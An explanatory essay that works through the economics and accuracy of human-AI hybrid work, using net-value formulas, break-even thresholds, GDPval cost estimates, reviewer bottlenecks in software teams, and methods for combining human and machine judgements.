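# When combined human and machine work beats either alone

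## The three ways to do a task and how to compare them

Someone who needs a task done can give it to a person, to a machine, or to both together. Researchers have studied the joint option since about 1960, under names such as man-computer symbiosis, intelligence augmentation and human-AI collaboration. The reason for combining them is that people and machines tend to be good at different things, so each should make up for the other's weaknesses. But a pair usually costs more than the machine alone and sometimes performs worse, so whether to use one depends on the task and on how serious a mistake would be.

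Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, uses the term "skill policy" for the choice of how to do a task. A human-only policy leaves the task to a person, a machine-only policy automates it fully, and a hybrid policy is any arrangement in which both contribute to the result. Hybrids vary widely, from a doctor who glances at a computer's suggestion before making a diagnosis to an editor who corrects machine translations.

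Insurance claims provide examples of all three ways. The German insurer Allianz reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, an article about its own use of AI, that it processed 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. The customer uploads a vet's invoice, and software reads it and checks details such as the date and policy number against the policy. Simple claims are paid within a few hours. If the software's result is uncertain, the claim goes to a human expert.

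Allianz uses a hybrid process in Australia for claims on food that spoils during power cuts. Its *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* gives the example of a homeowner who claims A$250 after a 20-hour outage. Seven AI agents, programs that each handle one part of the job, check the customer's cover, look for a matching storm in the weather data, screen for fraud and work out the amount, among other tasks. The last agent writes a summary, and a claims handler reads it and decides whether to pay. The claim reaches that final review in under five minutes, and claims below A$500 that used to take several days now take a day or less. Allianz has its employees take over sensitive and very complex claims, which are handled by humans alone or nearly so.

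The company reported these figures about its own project, and they mostly measure speed. To tell whether the claims handler in the Australian scheme is worth the salary, we would also need to know how often the agents are wrong, how many of their errors the handler catches, and how much an uncaught error costs.

### Net value

One piece of accounting puts those quantities together:

**net value = value of the output − cost of producing it − expected loss from errors**

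The expected loss is the probability of an error multiplied by its cost, including repair, compensation and damage to reputation. Zanardelli's formula uses the same components slightly differently. It multiplies output by a profit margin specific to each policy, which accounts for the production cost, then subtracts an error cost whenever performance falls short by more than a set threshold.

In an invented example, every claim that a claims desk settles is worth $60 to the insurer. A person costs $12 per claim and the machine costs $1. The hybrid uses both in full, so it costs $13. The loss term includes all the harm from wrong decisions, so nothing is counted twice.

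| Skill policy | Accuracy | Production cost | Net value if an error costs $50 | Net value if an error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 90% | $12 | $43 | −$52 |
| Machine-only | 94% | $1 | $56 | −$1 |
| Hybrid | 96% | $13 | $45 | $7 |

The hybrid is the most accurate option whether an error costs $50 or $1,000. With $50 errors, though, it earns $11 less per claim than the machine alone. It costs the insurer $12 more per claim, and making two fewer errors per hundred claims saves only $1 per claim. With $1,000 errors, the same improvement saves $20 per claim, which more than covers the extra $12 and makes the hybrid the best option.

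Somewhere in between lies the break-even point, the value of an input at which two policies have the same net value. Here it is $12 divided by 0.02, or $600 per error. More generally, when the outputs are worth the same, a hybrid beats the machine if

(machine's error rate − hybrid's error rate) × cost of an error > hybrid's production cost − machine's production cost.

Writers also use "break-even" for the point where a single policy's net value reaches zero. For the machine-only desk, that point is about $983 per error.

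In practice nobody knows these inputs exactly. A Monte Carlo simulation draws each uncertain number at random from an assumed distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results. Suppose the hybrid's error rate stays at 4%, while the machine's could be anywhere from 4% to 8% and the cost of an error anywhere from $100 to $1,100, with every value in each range equally likely. At the midpoints, 6% and $600, the hybrid and the machine break even. Yet over many draws the hybrid comes out ahead only about 41% of the time. Its average net value still equals the machine's, because it can be ahead by as much as $32 a claim but is never behind by more than $12. Zanardelli compares the three policies with this kind of simulation, and the results depend on the distributions assumed.

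### Augmentation and synergy

Most experiments measure performance but not cost. Even on performance alone, how well a hybrid does depends on what it is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two comparisons. Human augmentation means that the hybrid performs better than the person alone. Synergy means that it performs better than both the person alone and the machine alone.

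An experiment they discuss shows how much the two can differ. Participants judged a series of items after seeing a machine's prediction for each. The researchers changed only the task, keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the machine's accuracy the same. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the hybrid 69%. The augmentation was 14 points, but the hybrid fell 4 points short of the machine. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine 73% and the hybrid 90%, so the hybrid beat the better of the two by 9 points.

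Adding the machine improved on the human score more for the reviews (14 points against 9), but that was also the task where the machine alone did better than the combination. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. Where the machine could do the job alone, the combination's performance should be compared with the better of the person and the machine working alone.

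A hybrid can have synergy and still have a lower net value than the person or machine alone. At the invented claims desk, the hybrid had synergy, at 96% against 94%, but its net value was lower than the machine's when errors cost $50. A hybrid without synergy can also have the highest net value. Suppose a person gets 95% of claims right at $12 each and a machine gets 80% right at $1. In the hybrid, the machine prepares the file, the person spends a third of the usual time on it, and together they get 94% right at a total cost of $5. There is no synergy, since the person alone is more accurate. But with $50 errors, the hybrid's net value is $52, against $49 for the machine and $45.50 for the person, because it saves human time and loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

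Experiments score performance in different units, such as percentages, minutes or marks out of ten, so pooling their results requires a common scale. Analysts usually use a standardized effect size called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups), with a correction for small samples. If hybrids average 75 points, people alone average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, the uncorrected value is 0.5, and with 20 participants in each group the correction lowers it to 0.49. For measures where lower is better, such as error rates, analysts flip the sign so that a positive g always means better performance. On this scale, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found augmentation on average but no synergy in *AutoAnalysis*, a pooled analysis that AI agents keep up to date.

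A value of g is a number of standard deviations, so it can't be entered directly into the net-value sum. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that standardizing does not make a gain in speed equivalent to a gain in accuracy or creative quality for practical decisions. Even the same gain in accuracy, such as half a standard deviation, may be worth a lot in one job and very little in another.

From here on, augmentation means that the hybrid beats the person alone, and synergy means that it beats the better of the person alone and the machine alone. Other work uses "augmentation" differently. Zanardelli uses "genuine augmentation" as a synonym for synergy. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) uses the word for technology that lets people do things they never could before. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the AI model Claude, uses it for a pattern of use, a collaborative exchange in which the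 AI complements the user. Anthropic classed 52% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 as augmented and 45% as automated, but these figures don't measure whether the results were better.

### From symbiosis to tasks

The loose usage goes back to the field's founders. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) imagined a close partnership in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. His evidence was an informal diary of his working hours in 1957. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, converting other people's measurements into comparable form and plotting graphs. One man's diary is thin evidence, as he admitted, but the basic case for hybrids is still his argument that experts spend much of their time on things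 that a machine does better.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from what he called "semi-automatic" systems, which began as attempts at full automation and kept human operators for whatever proved infeasible to automate. A claims system that pays the easy cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person looks more like the semi-automatic kind. "Hybrid" covers both, since both raise the same question about net value. Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500 before then.

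Two years later the engineer Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He treated the trained person and their tools, language and methods as one system, and argued that improving it meant looking at how the parts interact. He gave the example of an architect designing a building on a computer screen. The computer, which he called the "clerk", calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what the building should be.

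Both men measured the partnership against the unaided person. Licklider predicted that it would perform intellectual operations "much more effectively than man alone can perform them", which would now be called augmentation. The unaided person was the natural baseline when hardly any machine could do such work by itself. As machines improve, using the machine alone becomes a serious alternative, and the harder comparison starts to matter.

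The economist Brynjolfsson separately contrasts helping workers with replacing them. He traces the aim of imitating people back to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. He argues that technologists, executives and policy-makers all have too much incentive to automate and too little to augment. As part of his case, he notes that the market price of an hour of human labour has risen more than tenfold since 1820, which he reads as a sign that technology has mostly made workers more valuable. That evidence covers whole economies over two centuries, so an insurer can't use it to decide how to handle a spoiled-food claim. His main worry is who ends up with the gains and the bargaining power. Net value as defined above counts only the gains and losses of whoever runs the task, so a policy can have the highest net value and still leave workers worse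 off.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, object that the line between automating and augmenting technology is hard to draw. London taxi drivers used to study for three to four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill and the drivers' wages fell, but the maps also augmented other people, letting almost anyone with a car offer rides. The same tool can therefore both automate and augment, depending on the person and the task.

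Economists had by then already moved from studying whole jobs to studying the tasks within them. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) described work as a series of tasks and asked which ones a computer could perform. They called a task routine if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit rules. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in nonroutine ones, such as solving new problems or persuading someone. As computing grew cheaper, employers should therefore have shifted human hours from routine to nonroutine tasks, and American data from 1960 to 1998 showed such a shift, concentrated in the industries that were computerizing fastest. They also pointed out that a machine can take over a task without reproducing everything a person does, as when cash machines replaced much of the work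 of bank tellers without checking signatures or making polite conversation.

Their examples of nonroutine work, driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on a cheque, are out of date, but researchers still use the method. *Automation and New Tasks*, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, analyses how tasks are divided between capital and labour, and treats automation as capital taking over a task that people used to do. In this framework, a firm chooses task by task, so it can automate the fraud check and leave the payout decision to a person.

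*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) also makes the choice a matter of degree within a task, with full automation at one end of a range. Its model measures how much uncertainty an AI system leaves for a person to resolve, and assumes that the human time required shrinks in proportion as the system becomes more accurate. If that is roughly right, a hybrid can cost less than the machine plus a full share of human work, which is what the invented claims desk paid for with its $13.

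## What a combination costs

The $13 for the invented claims desk was a cost sum, the full cost of the person plus the full cost of the machine. That sum is correct when both do the whole job, as when a radiologist and a program each read the same full scan. It is too high when an editor corrects a finished machine translation, because the machine has already done work that the editor would otherwise do.

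### Paying for both in full

A margin is the share of an output's value that remains after paying for production. If the person's margin is 0.5 and the machine's is 0.8, the person costs 0.5 of the value and the machine costs 0.2. A hybrid of the two costs 0.7, leaving a margin of 0.3. Zanardelli derives the range of hybrid margins in his simulation this way.

If we score performance from 0 to 1 and multiply it by the margin, even a perfect hybrid earns only 0.3, while the machine earns 0.8 times its performance. The hybrid can therefore earn more than the machine only if the machine's performance is below 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. A machine that performs at 0.6 earns 0.48, which no hybrid with these margins can reach. The person's margin is 0.5, so the hybrid can earn more than the person only if the person's performance is below 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

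These limits don't include the loss from errors. When all the costs are added up, a hybrid that includes a fairly good machine is worth its price only if it prevents expensive mistakes, because better output alone isn't enough.

Multiplying by a margin also makes the production cost fall when the output is poor. That suits a business that pays per usable unit, but salaries are fixed. If the hybrid costs a fixed 0.7 and the machine a fixed 0.2, a perfect hybrid still nets 0.3, and the machine nets its performance minus 0.2. The hybrid can then come out ahead only if the machine's performance is below 0.5, up from 0.375 with margins.

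### Saving the person's time

Suppose instead that the machine's contribution cuts the person's time on the task to a share *s* of the usual. If the machine costs *a* and the person would charge *h* for the whole task, the hybrid costs *a* + *sh*. The hybrid is cheaper than the person alone when the machine costs less than the person would charge for the time saved, or *a* < (1 − *s*)*h*.

With the same margins as before, a person who needs only a third of the usual time uses up about 0.17 of the value instead of 0.5. The hybrid's margin rises from 0.3 to 0.63, above the person's own 0.5. The hybrid can now beat the machine on output value if the machine's performance is below 0.79.

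A hybrid still can't cost less than the machine it contains. Saving the person time can make the hybrid cheaper than the person working alone, but it only reduces the extra cost over using the machine alone, which better work has to justify.

### Try the machine, then fix it yourself

How much time the person saves depends on how often the machine's work is usable. In the simplest arrangement, the machine attempts the task at a cost of *a* and a person reviews the result at a cost of *r*. The result is acceptable with probability *p*. If it isn't, the person does the whole task at a cost of *h*. The expected cost is

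*a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

The person alone would cost *h*, so the hybrid is cheaper when *a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h* < *h*. Rearranging gives

***p* > (*a* + *r*)/*h*.**

If the machine costs $2, review costs $40 and the person costs $280, the hybrid saves money only when more than 42/280, or 15%, of the machine's outputs are acceptable. When half are acceptable, the hybrid costs $182 on average, which is $98 less than using the person alone. When only one in ten is acceptable, it costs $294, which is $14 more.

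The price of the machine has little effect on the threshold here. A free machine would lower it only from 0.15 to 0.14, while halving the review time would lower it to 0.08.

The formula leaves out the cost of handing the task to the machine. Someone has to write the instructions and find the right files, and if that takes $28 of a person's time, the threshold rises to 70/280, or 0.25. The formula also treats a rejected draft as worthless, which makes the threshold too high when bad drafts can be corrected for less than the price of starting again. If correcting one costs $140, half that price, the hybrid costs at most $182 before the handoff is included, and trying the machine is cheaper even if every draft needs correcting. Finally, the formula assumes that the reviewer can tell good output from bad. Any error that gets past review adds to the expected loss in the net-value sum.

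The machine can also try again. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened before, and the person takes over after *n* failures. The expected saving compared with the person alone is then

(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) × (*h* − (*a* + *r*)/*p*).

The first bracket is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The second is the saving if the machine kept trying until it succeeded, and it is positive exactly when *p* is above (*a* + *r*)/*h*. Allowing more attempts therefore does not change this threshold, but it increases the saving when *p* is above it and the loss when *p* is below it.

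Attempts by the same machine are unlikely to be independent, though. A model that misreads a spreadsheet once may well misread it again. In the extreme case, the machine always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the other half, so retrying doesn't help. The table shows the expected cost per task, using the same prices of $2, $40 and $280.

| Attempts allowed | Half succeed, independently | Half succeed, failing together | One in ten succeeds, independently |
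|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $182 | $182 | $294 |
| 2 | $133 | $203 | $307 |
| 3 | $109 | $224 | $318 |

Whether to retry depends on the chance that the next attempt succeeds given that the earlier ones failed. The same derivation applies, with that chance in place of *p*. At these prices, another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 15%.

### The rule applied to professional work

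Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, apply this rule using real prices. GDPval is a benchmark that OpenAI built from work in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own jobs, and supplied a finished piece of work for each. For 220 of the tasks, other experts ranked unlabelled work from the models against unlabelled work from the professionals.

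A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes, worth $86. The models cost less than a dollar a task, so the share of outputs that had to be acceptable to break even was about 24% on cost and 27% on time. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an output as acceptable only if the grader rated it better than the professional's.

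In the cost results below, a figure above 1 means that using the model cost less than having the professional do the task, and a figure below 1 means it cost more.

| Model | Win rate | Model's fee alone | One attempt, then fix | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
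| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

The professional's fee was 474 times GPT-5's, but most of that saving disappears after adding the cost of reviewing GPT-5's work and having the professional redo 61% of the tasks. The hybrid costs about $307 a task, compared with $361 for the professional alone. With GPT-4o, which falls below the threshold, the hybrid costs about $402, and further attempts raise the cost.

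Beating an experienced professional is a stricter test than many employers would apply. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the human version and most often judged them acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. An employer who accepted all but these would use roughly 82% of GPT-5's work, and the cost would fall to about $150 a task, although some of that work would be worth less.

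The calculation also favors the models in other ways. It multiplies the average failure rate by the average human cost, but the models won most often on tasks of under two hours, so they tend to fail on the tasks that cost most to redo. Suppose a machine attempts equal numbers of $100 and $600 tasks, and succeeds on 60% of the $100 tasks and 20% of the $600 tasks. Multiplying the averages gives $210 of rework per task, but the actual figure is $260. Patwardhan and colleagues also say they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

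They also list some biases against the models. A professional would normally adjust the instructions after a failure and get faster at checking with practice. Human work usually needs checking too, but the calculation leaves that out. The 109 minutes is only a proxy for review time, because it comes from graders who were comparing finished versions of the same task. A reviewer in an office would have only the machine's version.

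The total also leaves out the time spent writing GDPval's prompts, which gave the models the full context for each task. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. An employer who saves time by writing shorter instructions may therefore lose it correcting the work.

The scores in the table are out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports scores on GDPval of 84.9% for that model and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures count ties as well as wins, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 39%. If 84.9% of outputs were acceptable and the other prices stayed the same, the hybrid would cost about $140 a task plus the model's fee, including $86 for review. If human review still cost $86 a task, even a model that never failed could make the work at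 most 4.2 times cheaper.

Newer models have come out since, but OpenAI's launch page for one of them, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no GDPval score. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark and rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 1,866 points. Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* puts the human experts' work at about 1,000 in the previous version. The gap suggests that the best models now do much better on these tasks than GPT-5 did, but an Elo rating doesn't measure what share of outputs would pass an employer's review.

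Fees have also gone up. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per task on its general Intelligence Index, a different set of tests, at $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1. These fees are several times what GPT-5 cost on GDPval, but a $7.63 fee would raise the GDPval threshold only from 24% to 26%.

### Experts with and without AI

GDPval calculated its scenarios without timing any experts as they worked with a model. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses records of experts who did work with AI. It mainly studies how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, but its design also allows a comparison of assisted and unassisted work.

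For each of the 220 GDPval tasks, the researchers had two finished versions with recorded times, one by an expert working without AI and one by a different expert using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary chat window. The second expert's time included writing prompts, waiting for answers, and checking and correcting them. The researchers also had GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, do every task alone.

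After weighting the occupations by employment and by their sectors' share of the economy, Zeinali and colleagues found that the experts with AI took about 23% less time, so *s* was about 0.77. A cost sum would have overstated what these experts cost, but they still spent most of the time the job takes without AI.

The 23% saving is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a 5% increase in time to a 46% saving. In the detailed results, it covers only the tasks on which GLM 5.2 matched the assisted expert. The paper's other figures imply that on tasks where GLM 5.2 matched the *unassisted* expert, the assisted experts' time was worth about 48% less, so the saving depends heavily on which tasks are in the sample. Some of it may also come from differences between the experts, since none of them did the same task both with and without assistance.

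GLM 5.2's work was at least as good as the unassisted experts' on about 58% of tasks, but it matched the assisted experts' work only about half as often. AI may therefore have improved the experts' work as well as speeding it up.

The judge, however, was another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of the 32 comparisons the experts checked. An automated judge might favour the style of documents that an AI helped to write, and Zeinali and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the judge's behaviour as well as the content. GLM 5.2 was also not the strongest model available. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Claude Fable 5 led all six of Artificial Analysis' industry rankings, while GLM 5.2 was the best open-weight model in five. A stronger model working alone would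 probably match the assisted experts more often.

GLM 5.2 took 22.7 minutes and cost $1.92 per task on average. Zeinali and colleagues valued its successful outputs at the wages of the experts it would replace and calculated a net value of $72.27 per task. That figure leaves out review, even though someone would have to identify the 58% of outputs that were good. GDPval's review cost of $86 would exceed that value. The comparison is rough because the two papers weight and time the tasks differently, but even half that review cost would offset more than half of the net value.

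Zeinali and colleagues also ran GLM 5.2 four times on each task, which gives some idea of how often repeated attempts fail on the same task. The first two attempts got the same verdict on 171 of the 220 tasks. If the other 49 split evenly, the second attempt succeeded on about 25 of the roughly 92 tasks that the first had failed. That 27% success rate, compared with 58% for first attempts, is only just above GDPval's 24% threshold, so a second attempt would barely cover the cost of its own review.

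Four attempts together raised the value of the output by 26%. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, the increase would have been about two-thirds. But each attempt started from scratch, and a model that gets feedback on its first failure might do better on its second.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

The cost estimates so far use an hourly rate for review, which assumes that an employer can always buy another hour. But often only a few people are qualified to check the work. Suppose ten experts each work 40 hours a week. At GDPval's 404 minutes per task, they finish 59 tasks a week without AI. If a machine drafts everything and only two of the ten can review, at 109 minutes per draft, the team finishes at most 44 tasks a week, so its output falls even though each task costs less.

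Delays begin before reviewers reach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, where work arrives at random and review times vary, the average time from arrival to completion is 1 divided by the spare capacity. If a reviewer can handle 10 items a day and receives 8, each item comes back after half a day on average. At 9 items a day the average is a full day, and at 9.5 it is two days.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of pressure at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April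 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

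The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

Quality showed no sign of a sudden drop. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes after merging them, and AI-written changes weren't followed by a disproportionate number of bug fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. If such problems appear later, they will add to the expected loss from errors, while the saving in review time has already counted as a gain.

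AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the final decision than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues interpret as reviewers engaging more without creating extra rework for the author. The 20% is elapsed time, and a pull request can sit untouched for most of that, so we can't raise *r* in the formula by 20%. AI-written changes may also differ from the others in ways the adjustment misses.

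The machine itself was also a significant cost. Spending on Claude Code, one of the company's AI tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request increased more than tenfold, to roughly $19, not counting the engineers' and reviewers' time. The company had no cap on tool budgets and was unusually keen on AI, so He and colleagues treat its productivity gain as an upper bound on what others should expect.

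The delays were worst for changes that got a proper human review. Before the surge, nine in ten of these were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change to the code. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, the equivalent figure peaked at 66 hours, then fell because the company sent a smaller share of them through human review.

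## When two judgements on the same case beat the better one

In most of the hybrids priced so far, the machine drafts and a person checks. The two can also judge the same case, such as whether a claim is valid or a mole is cancerous. That usually means paying for both in full, so the pair has to be more accurate than its better member to justify the cost. A second judge can only help on cases that the better judge gets wrong, so the benefit depends heavily on how often both are wrong on the same case.

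### How often both are wrong

Suppose a person and a machine each get 80% of cases right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so no rule for choosing between their answers can get more than 96% right.

Error correlation lowers that ceiling. To calculate it, score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then take the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the share of cases on which both are wrong as

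*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation. For two 80% judges this comes to 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*.

| Error correlation | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

To reach the ceiling, the pair must settle every disagreement in favour of whoever is right. Tossing a coin settles half of them correctly, which leaves the pair at 80% in every row of the table. More generally, a coin toss gives the mean of the two accuracies, so it can't beat the better judge.

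When one judge is more accurate than the other, the pair can beat the better judge only if their rule for settling disagreements does better than chance. If the machine is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, with independent errors, they disagree on 26% of cases and the machine is right in 69% of those. A hybrid therefore has synergy only if it settles more than 69% of disagreements correctly, because always siding with the machine already gets 69% right.

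*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns this into a test. It assumes that when the person and the machine agree, their shared answer is final. The hybrid then differs from the machine only when the two disagree and the person's answer is used, so it beats the machine if the person is right in more than half of those cases. Likewise, it beats the person if the machine is right in more than half of the disagreements where the machine's answer is used. Synergy requires both conditions to hold.

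They applied the test to seven sets of clinical data in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw a machine's answer and then made a final decision. Three of the sets showed synergy. The largest gain, 9 points on spinal X-rays, is based on only 12 images.

Two of the others show why a low error correlation isn't enough. The published counts give a correlation of only about 0.04 between the errors of radiologists reading knee scans and those of a simulated machine, which puts the ceiling at 95%. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the machine 80% and the final decisions 77%. In the 440 cases where the final decision sided with the radiologist against the machine, the machine was right 238 times. For endoscopists judging bowel lesions with a real AI tool, the correlation was higher, at about 0.36, and the ceiling was only 87%. But the endoscopists settled 69% of their disagreements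 with the tool correctly, and their final decisions were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the tool.

In Campagner and colleagues' counts for all four failures, doctors kept a wrong answer despite the machine's right one at least five times as often as they gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one. This suggests a different problem from the "dominance trap" the researchers blame, in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

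### Averaging two estimates

When the answer is a number, the two estimates can be averaged without deciding who is right. Suppose a repair will cost $1,000, the person estimates $900 and the machine estimates $1,060. The average is $980, which is closer than either estimate because one was too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. If both had been too high, the average would have been closer than the worse estimate but further off than the better one.

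Whether averaging pays over many cases depends on how much worse the worse judge is. Assume that neither judge leans high or low overall. Let the better judge's errors have a standard deviation of *σ* and the worse judge's *kσ*, with a correlation of *ρ* between them. The variance of the average's error is

(*σ*² + *k*²*σ*² + 2*ρkσ*²)/4.

The average beats the better judge when this is below *σ*². Dividing by *σ*² and rearranging gives

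***k*² + 2*ρk* < 3.**

If the two judges' errors are uncorrelated, averaging helps as long as the worse judge's errors are less than 73% larger than the better judge's. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 30%. With a correlation of 1, averaging never helps.

Suppose the better judge is typically off by $100 and the worse by $150. Their average is typically off by $90 if their errors are uncorrelated and by $109 if the correlation is 0.5, so averaging beats the better judge only in the first case. If both judges tend to guess too high, averaging doesn't remove the bias they share.

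Someone who knows *k* and *ρ* can do better with unequal weights. The best weight for the worse judge is (1 − *ρk*)/(1 + *k*² − 2*ρk*). If that judge's errors are twice as large as the better judge's and uncorrelated with them, the weight is one-fifth, and the typical error falls from the better judge's $100 to $89. A plain average would raise it to $112. If the correlation were 0.5 instead, the best weight would be zero.

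Averaging two answers can give a more accurate answer than either one, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The pair's accuracy is therefore not simply the mean of the two judges' accuracies, which can never be higher than the larger one (the mean of 80% and 90% is 85%).

### A second person as tiebreaker

Yes-or-no answers can't cancel in this way, so settling a disagreement requires more information, which can come from another judge. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a person and a machine decide independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

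Let *p* be each person's accuracy and *m* the machine's. The tree gets a case right if the first person and the machine are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. With independent errors its accuracy is

*pm* + *p*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*mp*.

For three judges who are each right 80% of the time, the tree's accuracy is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128, or 89.6%. The first person and the machine disagree on 32% of cases, so the tree uses 1.32 human ratings per case on average. A majority vote of three people is equally accurate but needs 2.32 ratings, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

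The invented claims desk pays $12 per human rating and $1 per machine rating. At those prices, the tree would cost $16.84 per claim and the three-person vote $27.84. The tree costs $15.84 more per claim than using only a machine that is 80% accurate, and it makes 9.6 fewer errors per hundred claims, so it is worth the money when an error costs more than $165.

The tree overrules the machine only when both people disagree with it. It therefore beats the machine if two people who agree against it are right more often than wrong, which with independent errors means

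*m*/(1 − *m*) < (*p*/(1 − *p*))².

With 80% people, the tree beats any machine that is less than 94% accurate. With 70% people, the limit is about 84%.

Correlation reduces this advantage because a second person who makes the same mistakes as the first adds little. Berger and colleagues model it by letting the machine and the second person sometimes copy the first person's answer. They measure the dependence with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If all three judges are 80% accurate and independent, the tree is 89.6% accurate. Its accuracy falls to 84.8% if kappa is 0.5 between the two people but 0 between the first person and the machine, and to 82.4% if both kappas are 0.5.

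To see how the tree would do in practice, the researchers used six existing sets of human and machine judgements. For each case, they combined the machine's answer with every ordered pair of people who had judged that case.

| Judgement | Cases | People | Machine | Tree's gain over a three-person vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, dermoscope images | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier | 10.4 points |
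| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Image classifier | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | Image classifier | 7.9 points |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | Simple statistical model | 2.3 points |
| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | Time-series model | 10.4 points |
| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 points |

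The tree also used 28% to 44% fewer human ratings than the vote and beat even majority votes of 15 people. Berger and colleagues picked the machine's cut-off between yes and no to suit the tree, but the gains remained when they chose the cut-off on some cases and tested it on others.

The machine alone still beat the tree on all six, so there was augmentation but no synergy. On five of the six, people's answers correlated more with each other's than with the machine's, so the second person was a weak check on the first. The tree lost to the machine even in the rearrest data, where the machine was only slightly more accurate than a single person.

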